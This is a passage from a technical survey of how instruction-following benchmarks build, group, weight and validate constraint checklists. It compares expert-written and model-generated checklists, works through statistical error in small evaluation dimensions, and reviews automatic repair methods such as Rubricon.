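Surge also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 similar examples, and its instruction success rate on AdvancedIF rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. This suggests the skill transfers to other prompts. But Surge's annotators also wrote the checklists for AdvancedIF, so the model may have partly learned what they tend to ask for.

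### Designs between the two

A builder can have experts list the constraints before they see the draft. The experts then compare the draft with their own list and look into every difference. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced their reliance on it.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used a similar order at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labeled what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. However, the model still had some influence on the annotators, because GPT-4o had helped refine their guidelines.

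Another option is for two experts to write checklists without seeing a draft or each other's work, and for a third to merge them. This also allows the builder to estimate how many constraints both experts missed. If they list $n_1$ and $n_2$ constraints, with $m$ in common, the second expert found a share $m/n_1$ of the first expert's constraints. If that is also the share the second expert found of all the constraints, the total is

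$$N \approx \frac{n_2}{m/n_1} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one expert lists nine constraints and the other lists eight, with six in common. The merged checklist has 11 items, and the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 6 = 12, so about one constraint is still missing. The true total is probably higher, because both experts tend to miss the same difficult constraints. The estimate fails if both have seen the same draft, since the draft makes their lists more alike.

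The draft can also serve as a final check on a checklist an expert has already written. Asking a model directly whether anything is missing may not work well. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, reports that model judges were good at detecting added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) but close to chance on missing content (0.50 to 0.63). A procedure that listed the important facts and then looked for each one in the note caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.

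*Rubricon* includes a similar step for checklists. A model splits the prompt into atomic requirements and marks each as covered, partly covered or not covered by the current checklist. For an evaluation set, the expert should then decide which uncovered requirements to add.

The model should not rewrite the expert's items at this stage. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), having a model reword and expand human-written criteria reduced agreement between automatic and human grading by 15% to 20%.

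*Xpertbench* (2026) combines a model's draft with the prompt writer's knowledge of what they intended. A model drafts the rubric, and the prompt's writer or another expert develops it. At least one more expert reviews the result, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. Having the writer develop the draft is a sensible compromise, but the writer still sees the model's list first.

### Comparing cost and gain

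Let $R_D$ be the draft's checklist recall, measured against a complete list of the constraints, and let $R_E$ be the recall of an expert who writes unaided. If a reviewer notices a share $s$ of the constraints missing from the draft, then

$$\text{recall after review} = R_D + (1 - R_D)\,s$$

Reviewing the draft gives higher recall than writing unaided if

$$s > \frac{R_E - R_D}{1 - R_D}$$

If a draft has 80% recall and an expert writing from scratch has 85%, reviewing the draft gives higher recall only if the reviewer notices more than a quarter of the missing constraints. If the draft is more complete than the expert's own list, as in the study of discharge notes, reviewing gives higher recall even if the reviewer adds nothing.

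The table below compares five designs using invented but plausible figures. Writing a checklist takes 30 minutes, reviewing a draft takes 15, making a quick list takes 10, and comparing or merging two lists takes 10. The draft and the unaided expert have the recall given above, and a quick list has a recall of 70%. A reviewer who starts with the draft notices 20% of the constraints it omits. In all other cases, people and models miss constraints independently of each other.

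| Design | Expert time per prompt | Checklist recall |
|---|---|---|
| Review the draft | 15 minutes | 84% |
| Write the checklist unaided | 30 minutes | 85% |
| Make a quick list, then review the draft | 25 minutes | 94% |
| Write the checklist, then compare it with the draft | 40 minutes | 97% |
| Two experts write separately, and a third merges | 70 minutes | 98% |

On these assumptions, the quick list makes the best use of time, because ten extra minutes raise recall from 84% to 94%. Using a second expert takes nearly twice as much time as the final check with a draft and adds only about one percentage point of recall. In practice, all three combined designs would gain less, because misses are not independent. Recall also does not count the invented items that merging can add.

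No published experiment appears to have compared reviewing a draft with writing from scratch for instruction-following checklists. *Rubricon* predicts that having experts edit model-written rubrics would save an enormous amount of time, but it leaves the best form of collaboration to future research.

The most important unknown is $s$, which a builder could measure with a small test. The builder would take 100 finished checklists, delete one known constraint from each, add one invented item, and give them to reviewers as ordinary drafts. The share of deleted constraints that the reviewers restore estimates $s$, and the share of invented items that they remove shows how well they catch items that don't belong.

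## Grouping constraints into evaluation dimensions

Once every prompt has a reviewed checklist, the builder can calculate one success rate for the whole set. That number doesn't tell a developer whether a model tends to miss word limits or get the tone wrong. Many builders therefore label each checklist item with a category and report a separate score for each category, or evaluation dimension. If $D$ is the set of items with a given label and $n_D$ is the number of items in it, then

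$$\text{dimension score} = \frac{1}{n_D}\sum_{(i,j)\in D} r_{ij}$$

For the water notice, the word limit might go under length, the day and hours under content, and the item about alarm under tone. The builder can take these categories from a list written in advance or form them by grouping similar constraints from the data.

### Sorting into a fixed list

A fixed list of categories is quick to apply and helps readers compare evaluation sets that use the same list. *IF-RewardBench* merges the categories of four earlier papers into seven primary and 54 secondary ones. But constraints outside the list are easy to lose. Canaverde and colleagues have the extractor assign each constraint to one of four categories in the same call that extracts it, so a constraint that fits none of them may be left out of the checklist.

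Sorting RealInstruct's 1,055 reviewed user constraints by IFEval's 25 types would mean discarding almost 94% of them, because only 6.3% (about 66) match a type. Eleven of the types never appear, and the other 14 average fewer than five constraints each. This is an extreme case, since IFEval's types only had to be checkable by a program.

Ferraz and colleagues also sorted the constraints by hand into 22 groups of their own. These fit the data better, but not well:

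| Group | Constraints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Others | 304 | 28.8% |
| Include something specific | 278 | 26.4% |
| Do something for each item in the response | 68 | 6.4% |
| Tone or writing style | 62 | 5.9% |
| Avoid something | 56 | 5.3% |
| All remaining groups | 287 | 27.2% |

More than half of the constraints are in the two largest groups, which are too broad to be useful. "Others" includes both keeping a story suspenseful and passing AI detection tools, so a developer would not know what to fix after a low score. Ferraz and colleagues based their groups mainly on the categories of existing benchmarks, which may be why so many constraints fit none of them. Other groups are tiny. Forbidden words and phrase frequency have two constraints each, so a model can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on each group.

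### Grouping upward from the data

The alternative is to read the constraints first and name the categories afterward. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, derives its ten categories from developers' instructions, review comments and feedback, with the stated aim of leaving few constraints unclassified.

In *CFBench*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale for a Chinese benchmark of 1,000 prompts. They started with 800,000 logged queries and over 300,000 examples from language-processing datasets. Removing near-duplicates and instructions of extreme length left about 30,000. GPT-4 extracted about 5,000 distinct constraints from these. Three experts reduced the constraints to 1,000 and grouped them into 10 primary and 25 secondary categories.

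Even so, the categories don't come purely from the data. The extraction prompt names four common types of constraint (content, numerical, style and format), and these became the four largest categories in the finished benchmark. These types may be the most common, but a model is also more likely to extract the types its prompt names.

CFBench has 1,385 content constraints and only 160 rule constraints, which set out a procedure or logic to follow. These counts don't show what users ask for either, because Zhang and colleagues had language models add constraints to simpler requests, with the secondary categories as suggestions, and balanced the types in the final set.

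For *CCR-Bench*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected constraints partly by difficulty. They used a model to extract constraints from public instruction datasets and clustered them. Over 90% fell into a few clusters, such as quantity, content format and logical reasoning. They chose constraints that are common in practice and that leading models often fail, and sorted them into four categories: formatting and structuring, required content, reasoning, and the scenario the response has to suit. Gemini 2.5 Pro then added constraints from these categories to 80 basic instructions. Experts reviewed and refined the results, and the final set has 64 instructions with two to six constraints each.

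This makes the test hard, but its scores can't measure how well models handle formatting in general. Formatting requests that models nearly always satisfy were unlikely to be selected, even if users make them every day.

Mao and Chen (2026) combine both approaches in *IFHierBench*. They studied 1,232 prompt templates from applications on GitHub, each with at least one explicit output constraint. GPT-5.4 labeled the output format that each template required, starting with only two categories, JSON and Markdown. The model could propose a new category when none fit, and a person then accepted the proposal or merged it into an existing category.

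About half of the templates (50.8%) required only free text. Labeled sections were the most common structured format (15.0%), followed by JSON (14.0%), lists (12.7%) and Markdown (8.9%). Mao and Chen's two initial categories would not have covered labeled sections.

IFHierBench has 10 structural constraints derived from these formats. The other 25 concern the text itself and come from IFEval and the 2024 benchmark by Wen, Ke and colleagues, so this part of IFHierBench still has the weaknesses of a fixed list.

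Constraints can be grouped by how deeply they are nested as well as by type. For example, a word limit may apply to one field inside a list inside a JSON object. Mao and Chen also report scores by nesting depth. GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in 86.7% of the prompts without nesting but in only 35.3% of those with three levels. Scores for lists and word limits alone would not have shown this drop.

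### When one kind of constraint dominates a category

In CCR-Bench, every model scored lowest on formatting and structuring. The detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show why:

| Formatting constraint | Score |
|---|---|
| Table format | 100% |
| Number of headings | 96.9% |
| Content structure | 93.7% |
| Number of paragraphs | 91.4% |
| Text style | 85.5% |
| Structural framework | 81.8% |
| Word limit | 5.8% |
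| **Whole category** | **62.3%** |

A developer who saw only the category score of 62.3% might try to improve the model's formatting in general, when the problem is almost entirely word limits. Word limits must account for about a third of the category's items for its score to be this low. They probably also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest constraint success rate of the nine model configurations (75.8%) but the lowest instruction success rate (6.4%).

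CFBench has a similar problem. Within its numerical category, models did poorly on word and sentence counts but better on the number of documents to write.

### The sampling error of a small dimension

Dividing such categories further makes the scores more informative, but it leaves fewer items in each dimension. If a model satisfies a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

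$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 80%, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} = 0.063 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.020$$

With 400 items, the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 84%. With 40 items, it is about 68% to 92%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one.

The true uncertainty is usually larger, because items from the same prompt are not independent. A model that misreads a request, answers in the wrong language or stops halfway will fail several items at once. IFHierBench makes this dependence explicit by failing every constraint on a required section if the response lacks that section. Gemini 3 Flash satisfied every constraint in 33.2% of the prompts but only 24.1% of the individual constraints. The first figure is higher because the prompts it passed had few constraints, and in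 many of the others a single structural mistake failed a group of constraints.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a formula for this effect by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Let $\bar{n}$ be the average number of items per prompt in the dimension and $\rho$ the correlation between two items from the same prompt, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always pass or fail together. The variance then grows by the factor

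$$DEFF = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

and the standard error by its square root. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, and a score of 80%:

| Items | Prompts | Equivalent number of independent items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 100 | 211 | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 6.3 points |
| 40 | 10 | 21 | 8.7 points |

A builder who wants a precise score should therefore add prompts instead of adding more items to the same prompts.

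Grading the same responses repeatedly doesn't help much either. In the medical part of CCR-Bench, experts corrected, extended and pruned the extracted constraints and grouped them into 15 types, but the set has only 40 samples. One type covers how to fill in a patient's family history, and its scores are consistent with seven samples graded ten times each. DeepSeek R1 scored 71.4% on this type. If there are seven samples, the standard error of that score is about 17 points, no matter how many times the judge grades each response.

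A builder can estimate the standard error of a dimension's score without knowing $\rho$ by resampling whole prompts. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for any group of related items. The method draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each drawn prompt's items in that dimension, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the resulting scores estimates the standard error.

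Error estimates are less reliable for small dimensions. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, prompts) for the standard correction, which underestimates the error when there are fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal-distribution intervals for sets with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model satisfies all 40 items in a dimension, the standard error formula wrongly gives an error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 93% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

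Reporting many dimensions also produces false discoveries. Suppose two models are equally good and a researcher tests each dimension at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 40% with 10 dimensions and 72% with 25. *evalci* can correct for this, but only if the researcher includes every comparison, not just the striking ones.

### Constraints that fit two dimensions

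Some of CFBench's categories describe what a constraint is about, such as content or format. Others describe how the user expresses it, such as inverse constraints, which rule something out. A ban on political topics is therefore both a content constraint and an inverse one. In one sample prompt, the user requests a seven-character quatrain, a Chinese poem of four lines with seven characters each. This constraint is labeled "pragmatic", a type of linguistic constraint, although it also fixes the format and the length.

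One doubtful label can have a large effect on a small group's score. RealInstruct's group for conclusions has only four constraints, and one of them is a plot event: a band in a TV series finds a manager by the end of the season. That constraint makes up a quarter of the group's score.

Giving each item only one label keeps the totals simple but forces arbitrary choices. For *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on single constraints, a language model proposed one of eight types for each constraint, but reviewers could assign several. When items can have several labels, the builder has to calculate the overall score from the original list so that no item counts twice. Suppose a set of ten items has five format items and six length items, with one item in both groups. If a response fails only the shared item, it scores 80% on format, 83% on length and 90% overall. Both dimension scores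 are below the overall score, which may confuse readers, so the paper should mention the overlap.

Another solution is to give each item two labels, one for its subject and one for how the user expresses it, and to report the two sets of scores in separate tables.

### Equal weights and priorities

A builder who combines dimensions into one score has to decide how much each should count. Here are two invented models, with the numbers of content and rule constraints from CFBench:

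| | Content (1,385 items) | Rules (160 items) | Every item counts equally | Both dimensions count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 86.9% | 75.0% |
| Model B | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

Model A wins if every item has equal weight, but Model B wins if the two dimensions have equal weight. Weighting the dimensions equally makes one rule item count as much as almost nine content items. The builder's own choices determine the size of each category, so it is hard to justify either giving rule items this extra weight or letting content dominate the score.

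Zhang and colleagues use yet another average for their constraint score. They calculate the share of satisfied items for each prompt and then average these shares over all prompts, so an item counts more in a short checklist than in a long one. The three prompts in the first section's example would score 85% by this method instead of 83%.

None of these averages considers how much the user cares about each requirement. CFBench therefore marks every item as primary or secondary. If a response misses any primary item, it fails. Otherwise, let $A_i$ be the share of secondary items that it satisfies. It passes if

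$$0.5 + 0.5A_i > 0.8$$

that is, if it satisfies more than 60% of the secondary items. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using feedback from users.

One of their examples is a request for an introduction to two language models, with numbered points, at most 100 words and at most 10 sentences. The content is the primary requirement, and the numbering and the two length limits are secondary.

| Response misses | Constraints satisfied | All satisfied? | Passes with priorities? |
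|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| One secondary item | 75% | No | Yes |
| Two secondary items | 50% | No | No |
| The content | 75% | No | No |

The priorities distinguish a useful introduction without numbered points from a numbered text that leaves out what the user wanted to know. They make less difference in short checklists, because a response with only one or two secondary items still has to satisfy everything. CFBench prompts average about 2.4 secondary items.

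On 100 responses from a small model, verdicts based on priorities agreed better with experts (a kappa of 0.77) than an overall score that GPT-4o gave directly (0.60). But Zhang and colleagues don't compare these verdicts with the ordinary instruction success rate, so the improvement may come from the checklist rather than the priorities. Using priorities also reverses the order of some models. For example, o1-preview is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the instruction success rate (63.4% to 62.6%) but behind with priorities (71.8% to 72.3%). With 1,000 prompts, differences this small could easily be chance.

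The main objection to priorities is that users rarely state them. A word limit is secondary in CFBench's examples, but it is essential for someone filling in a form that cuts off text after 100 words. It is therefore better to report unweighted success rates as the main result, with the priority score beside them. If the builder also publishes the verdict, label and priority for each item, readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

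## Omitted and invented constraints

A dimension's score covers only the constraints on the checklist. If the extractor overlooks a requirement about tone and the reviewer doesn't notice, the tone score will leave it out. The extractor might also add an item on courtesy that the user did not ask for, which would then count toward the tone score.

To measure these faults, researchers compare a checklist with a reference checklist, usually one that experts wrote. Let the reference have $M$ items, and let the other checklist contain $H$ of them. Let that checklist have $K$ items in total, of which $V$ are invented, meaning that the prompt neither states nor implies them. Then

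$$\text{checklist recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{rate of invented items} = \frac{V}{K}$$

Someone has to check every item against the prompt to find $V$. Many researchers instead count the items that match nothing in the reference, which can give a different number. The extractor's draft for the water notice had four items, and so did the reviewed checklist. Only two of them matched (the notice itself, and the day and hours), so the draft's recall was 50% and half of its items were unmatched. But only one unmatched item, the apology, was invented. The other, "about 80 words", was a real constraint with the wrong wording.

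### How omissions change the scores

Omitting an item can turn a failure into a pass but not the reverse, so it can lower the instruction success rate in only one case. If the omitted constraint was the only item for its prompt and the builder discards prompts with empty checklists, the set loses a prompt that the model may have passed.

The constraint success rate can move either way. Suppose responses satisfy $S$ of $T$ items, and the checklists then lose $k$ items, $s$ of which the responses had satisfied. The new rate is higher than the old one exactly when

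$$\frac{S-s}{T-k} > \frac{S}{T} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{s}{k} < \frac{S}{T}$$

that is, when the model did worse on the omitted items than on the whole set. Take a model that satisfies 850 of 1,000 items, and checklists that omit 200 of them:

| Satisfied among the 200 omitted items | Rate on the remaining 800 |
|---|---|
| 120 (60%) | 730/800 = 91% |
| 170 (85%) | 680/800 = 85% |
| 190 (95%) | 660/800 = 82.5% |

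The top row is probably the most realistic. An extractor and a tested model can both easily miss a requirement that the user only implies or buries in a long sentence.

Omitted and invented constraints can have a large effect on the measured instruction success rate. Suppose every prompt has six constraints and a model satisfies each of them 90% of the time, independently. It fully satisfies 53% of the prompts, but if the checklists contain only three of the six constraints, its measured rate is 73%. If the extractor also adds three invented items to each checklist, and the model happens to satisfy each of these 90% of the time as well, the measured rate drops back to 53%. This matches the true rate only by coincidence, because half of the checklist items are requirements that no user set.

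Omissions can also reverse a ranking. Suppose each prompt has four explicit and two implicit constraints. Model A satisfies 95% of the explicit ones and 70% of the implicit ones, while Model B satisfies 90% of both. Model B satisfies all six constraints more often, with an instruction success rate of 53% to Model A's 40%. If the checklists omit the implicit constraints, Model A scores higher, 81% to 66%.

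### Comparing generated checklists with experts' checklists

The most detailed evidence on how often extractors make these mistakes comes from *RubricBench*. It has 1,147 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with two responses and a label for the one that people preferred. The prompts are 36.5% general chat, 23.9% coding, 23.8% science and mathematics, 8.8% instruction following and 7.0% safety.

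Experts wrote a checklist of 2 to 10 yes/no items for each prompt using only the instruction, so the responses could not influence their choices. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and kept only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most of the final checklists have four to six items.

The builders then ran five automatic methods and had a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, match the generated items to the experts' items. Two items counted as a match only if essentially the same responses would satisfy both. On a sample of 200 generated items, human annotators agreed with the model's decision 79% of the time.

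| Method | Average number of items | Checklist recall | Items without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Even the best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of the experts' items, though its list was about three times as long as theirs. The paper suggests that CheckEval did best because it starts from general criteria that people wrote.

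These differences greatly affected judging. The builders asked seven language models to pick the better response in each pair with no checklist, with a checklist the model had generated itself, and with the experts' checklist. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Experts' checklist | Gain over own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
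| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

All seven model judges gained 22 to 28 points from the experts' checklists. Human evaluators also did better with them. On a sample of 100 pairs, they chose the preferred response 92% of the time with the experts' checklists and 61% of the time with Gemini's. This is good evidence that the generated checklists were at fault, not just the judges who applied them.

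Generating more checklists did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 checklists instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many it sampled. Repeated refinement also made little difference. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two items chosen at random from the experts' checklists.

In one case from the benchmark, the generated checklist both omits a constraint and invents one. A user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The experts' checklist requires the response to say so and to state which cases its code covers. The generated checklist leaves this out and adds a requirement for a specific software library that the user never mentioned. Using that checklist, the judge accepted a response that falsely claimed to handle everything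 and rejected the one that was honest about its limits.

### How far these figures apply to instruction following

There are several reasons to think that omission and invention are smaller problems in instruction-following sets, where a recall of 26% to 54% would be alarming and an invention rate of 54% to 76% even more so.

An unmatched item isn't necessarily wrong. The senior reviewer removed any criterion the two annotators didn't agree on, so a generated item could be the same as one an expert had written and still be unmatched. A generated item also counts as unmatched if it is slightly broader than the experts' version.

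A separate check in the paper gives a much lower rate of invention. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated 732 generated items and 574 items by experts from 1 to 5 for how necessary they were. It gave the lowest rating, for requirements that the user had neither mentioned nor needed, to 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the experts' items. The experts' figure means either that experts invent requirements too or that Claude was too harsh. The true rate of invention is probably somewhat above 18%, because a rating of 2 covers items based on reading too much into the request, and the paper doesn't report how many items received a 2.

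Some of the extra items are also repetitions. If the experts' checklists average about five items, about 4.2 of OpenRubric's 15.4 items per prompt match an expert item, but they cover only roughly 2.4 distinct expert items. OpenRubric's extraction prompt encourages this repetition. Its sample answer has one item requiring exactly five points and another listing "fewer or more than 5 points" as a pitfall. A reviewer can delete such duplicates quickly, but if they stay, a response with six points fails two items for one mistake.

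The experts' checklists also include requirements the user did not state. Some follow clearly from the prompt, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents. Others are debatable. For example, one user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' checklist requires the response to ask for the rate and forbids a calculation based on a guess, but many users would be happy with a response that assumed 3%, said so, and calculated the result.

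For the safety prompts, the experts' checklist items often require a refusal. Refusing may be the right standard for a chatbot, but it is the opposite of what the user asked for, so an extractor that lists only the user's constraints will always miss this requirement. These prompts account for some of the largest gaps in the paper. The next table compares the same judges using checklists from the OpenRubric method and using the experts' checklists.

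| Type of prompt | DeepSeek V3.2: generated | DeepSeek V3.2: experts' | Gain | Gemini 3 Flash: generated | Gemini 3 Flash: experts' | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 62.9% | 71.0% | 8.1 | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 55.6% | 89.2% | 33.6 | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 |
| Coding | 58.7% | 92.6% | 33.9 | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 |
| Safety | 31.3% | 95.0% | 63.7 | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 |
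| General chat | 61.3% | 79.7% | 18.4 | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 |

On the instruction-following prompts, the experts' checklists improved accuracy by only 8 to 11 points, probably because users state most of their requirements in such prompts, so the extractor has less to infer. The exact size of these gains is uncertain because there are only about 100 of these prompts, and each gain is about 8 to 11 more correct choices.

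The builders also chose pairs that are unusually hard to judge, such as those in which the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had better formatting, or sounded more confident. This explains why some judges without a checklist did worse than random guessing. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 71.0% for TICK and 73.0% for RocketEval on nine ordinary sets of response pairs. In *RubricBench*, they reached at most 50.4% and 56.6%, although the two papers used different models.

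Easier pairs raise accuracy without making the checklist more complete. The bad response in an easy pair usually fails several requirements, so a checklist that omits one can still identify it. But an instruction-following set has to detect responses that fail only one requirement, so the omission matters just as much as it does in a hard pair.

*RubricBench* does not report recall separately for instruction-following prompts or for explicit constraints. The closest figure comes from AdvancedIF, where Llama 4 Maverick missed roughly 36% of the experts' items before special training. That miss rate is lower than any of the five methods' above, but still too high for a builder to use unreviewed checklists.

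### Requirements that take professional knowledge

Extractors have particular trouble with specialist tasks. For *ExpertLongBench*, a benchmark of long professional documents, GPT-4o drafted one checklist for each of three tasks:

| Task | Experts' items | GPT-4o's items |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a legal case | 26 | 20 |
| Write a clinical note | 29 | 22 |
| Describe a molecule | 6 | 7 |

The paper doesn't report how many of the experts' items GPT-4o missed. But if each GPT-4o item covered at most one expert item, its recall was at most 77% for the legal task and 76% for the clinical one. For the molecule, GPT-4o left out the conjugate acid and the conjugate base, although its list was longer than the experts'.

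The items GPT-4o added included one on whether a legal summary was neutral, which graders would interpret differently. Another was on whether a legal expert had reviewed the summary, which nobody could tell by reading it. These faults matter more here than in a set with a separate checklist for each prompt, because graders apply the same items to every response to a task.

However, the legal prompt contained few constraints for GPT-4o to extract. The prompt was for a clear and precise summary with the key facts, procedural history and significant rulings, and experts spent more than ten hours turning the conventions of their profession into 26 checklist items. On another legal task, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 6.2 to 32.5 when the researchers included the experts' full checklist in its prompt, so the ordinary prompt evidently did not convey much of what the experts wanted. A low score on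 such a benchmark may fairly measure professional skill, but it is a poor measure of how well the model follows instructions.

Experts can't always state their own criteria either. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) describe these criteria as often tacit and undocumented, and use a language model to infer rubrics from experts' margin comments on drafts. A builder could use such comments to suggest additions to a checklist, but would still have to check which additions follow from the prompt.

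*RubricRAG* compares generated criteria with those that physicians wrote for HealthBench. Qwen3-14B generated criteria from the medical query, either alone or with physicians' rubrics for similar queries as examples. Criteria were matched using a similarity score from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.2, adding the examples reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the share of generated criteria that matched none of the physicians' from 55.7% to 41.6%.

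With a threshold of 0.1, only 8.7% of the criteria written without examples were unmatched. The same rubrics can therefore look mostly invented or almost entirely sound, depending on how similar two criteria must be to match. A paper that reports recall or invention rates should state its matching rule and give examples of borderline cases.

Matching can also miss serious errors. One query in *RubricRAG* is from a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The rubric the model wrote without examples has ten criteria, all describing good behavior. Five have positive points, totaling 17, but the other five, such as not downplaying the urgency, have negative points, totaling -17. HealthBench's scoring method adds up the points for every criterion a response satisfies, so a response that satisfied all ten would score zero.

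A criterion whose weight has the wrong sign can still match a physician's criterion in meaning and so raise recall. Across 300 queries, the average score was 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics and -0.035 with the rubrics written without examples. Reversed signs probably account for some of this difference. A yes/no checklist without weights can have the same problem if its builder counts "yes" as success on an item such as "Does the response alarm the residents?"

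Newer models may find more of the experts' requirements. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6 write checklists for reviews of companies and contracts from each task's instructions and documents. Experts had written 58 to 73 items for each task, and a single call to the model recovered 78% of them on average. Recall rose to 87% when the researchers combined several kinds of search, such as going through the contracts provision by provision and following each person or company from document to document.

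The combined search had higher recall, but it produced between 336 and 478 candidate items per task, a list that somebody then has to prune. When an automatic ranking selected the best 60, they covered only 35% of the experts' items, although a better choice of 60 could have covered all the experts' items that the pool contained. Two methods that used a language model to prune the list removed useful items and made the checklists worse overall.

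Karkehabadi and colleagues also found that each new kind of search raised recall by 6 to 10 points, while extra output from the existing kinds added at most 1.5 points. Their study has only four test tasks, and the same model wrote the items and decided which ones matched, with no human check. The 78% is therefore not directly comparable with the lower figures in *RubricBench*.

### Looking for gaps with deliberately bad responses

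*Rubricon* is the most developed attempt to repair generated checklists automatically. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then looks for missing criteria in four ways:

- It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It splits the prompt into requirements and adds those that the rubric doesn't cover.
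- It writes bad responses, has a model list their defects without seeing the rubric, and adds criteria for the defects that the rubric would miss.
- It writes a response that should satisfy every criterion, has a model list what a good answer would still need, and adds that.

Finally, it deletes criteria that seem misleading. The researchers tested the result by scoring eight models' responses with both the generated rubric and an expert's, then calculating the rank correlation between the scores. A value of 1 would mean that both rubrics put the responses in the same order. The table gives averages over four benchmarks after each step.

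| Step | Rank correlation | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Requirements in the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Defects of bad responses | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Omissions from a supposedly complete response | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Deletion | 0.408 | 26.7 |

A second round of additions and deletions raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. On the response pairs from *RubricBench*, Rubricon's advantage was negligible (59.8% to 59.3%, with a standard error of 1.9 points). These percentages exclude roughly half of the comparisons because the two scores were too close.

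The check against the prompt added less than one criterion per rubric and didn't change the correlation. Either the drafts already covered most of what the prompts stated, or the model failed to detect what was missing. The first explanation fits the small gap on instruction-following prompts. Most of the improvement came from the probes with sample responses, which can add both real requirements and preferences the user never had.

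Yang and colleagues use a similar probe. One model tries to write a bad response that satisfies the whole checklist. If the response gets full marks and a second model confirms that it has a serious defect, a third model revises the checklist so that the response loses marks. Over the nine ordinary sets of pairs, this raised accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%. Accuracy was 72.8% without the adversarial goal and 71.7% without writing out the responses, so the full gain required both.

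One of their examples also shows how such repairs can go wrong. A response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original checklist tests only the name. The repaired checklist adds a factual check, which catches the error. But if that check requires the answer to place Paris in Europe, it will also penalize a response that says only "Paris", which is all the user wanted to know.

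The probe is safer when a person decides what to do with the result. Suppose the checklist for the water notice lacks the item about avoiding alarm. A model asked for a bad notice that passes every item might write 70 words about imminent danger. A reviewer who compares this notice with the manager's message will probably spot the missing item more easily than by rereading the checklist. If the bad notice is merely curt, the reviewer can decide that the manager didn't ask for courtesy and leave the checklist unchanged.

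Rubricon's deletion step is less suitable for an instruction-following set. It removes a criterion if the strong model's pass rate is more than 10 points below the weak model's. Suppose a weak model writes three short notices, all under 80 words, and a stronger model writes five more detailed ones, of which only three are under 80 words. The difference is 60% - 100% = -40 points, so Rubricon would delete the word limit, although the manager stated it explicitly and the stronger model violated it in two of its notices. Rubricon's builders recommend that experts review the rubric, and those experts should check the deleted criteria too.

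### Estimating how many constraints are still missing

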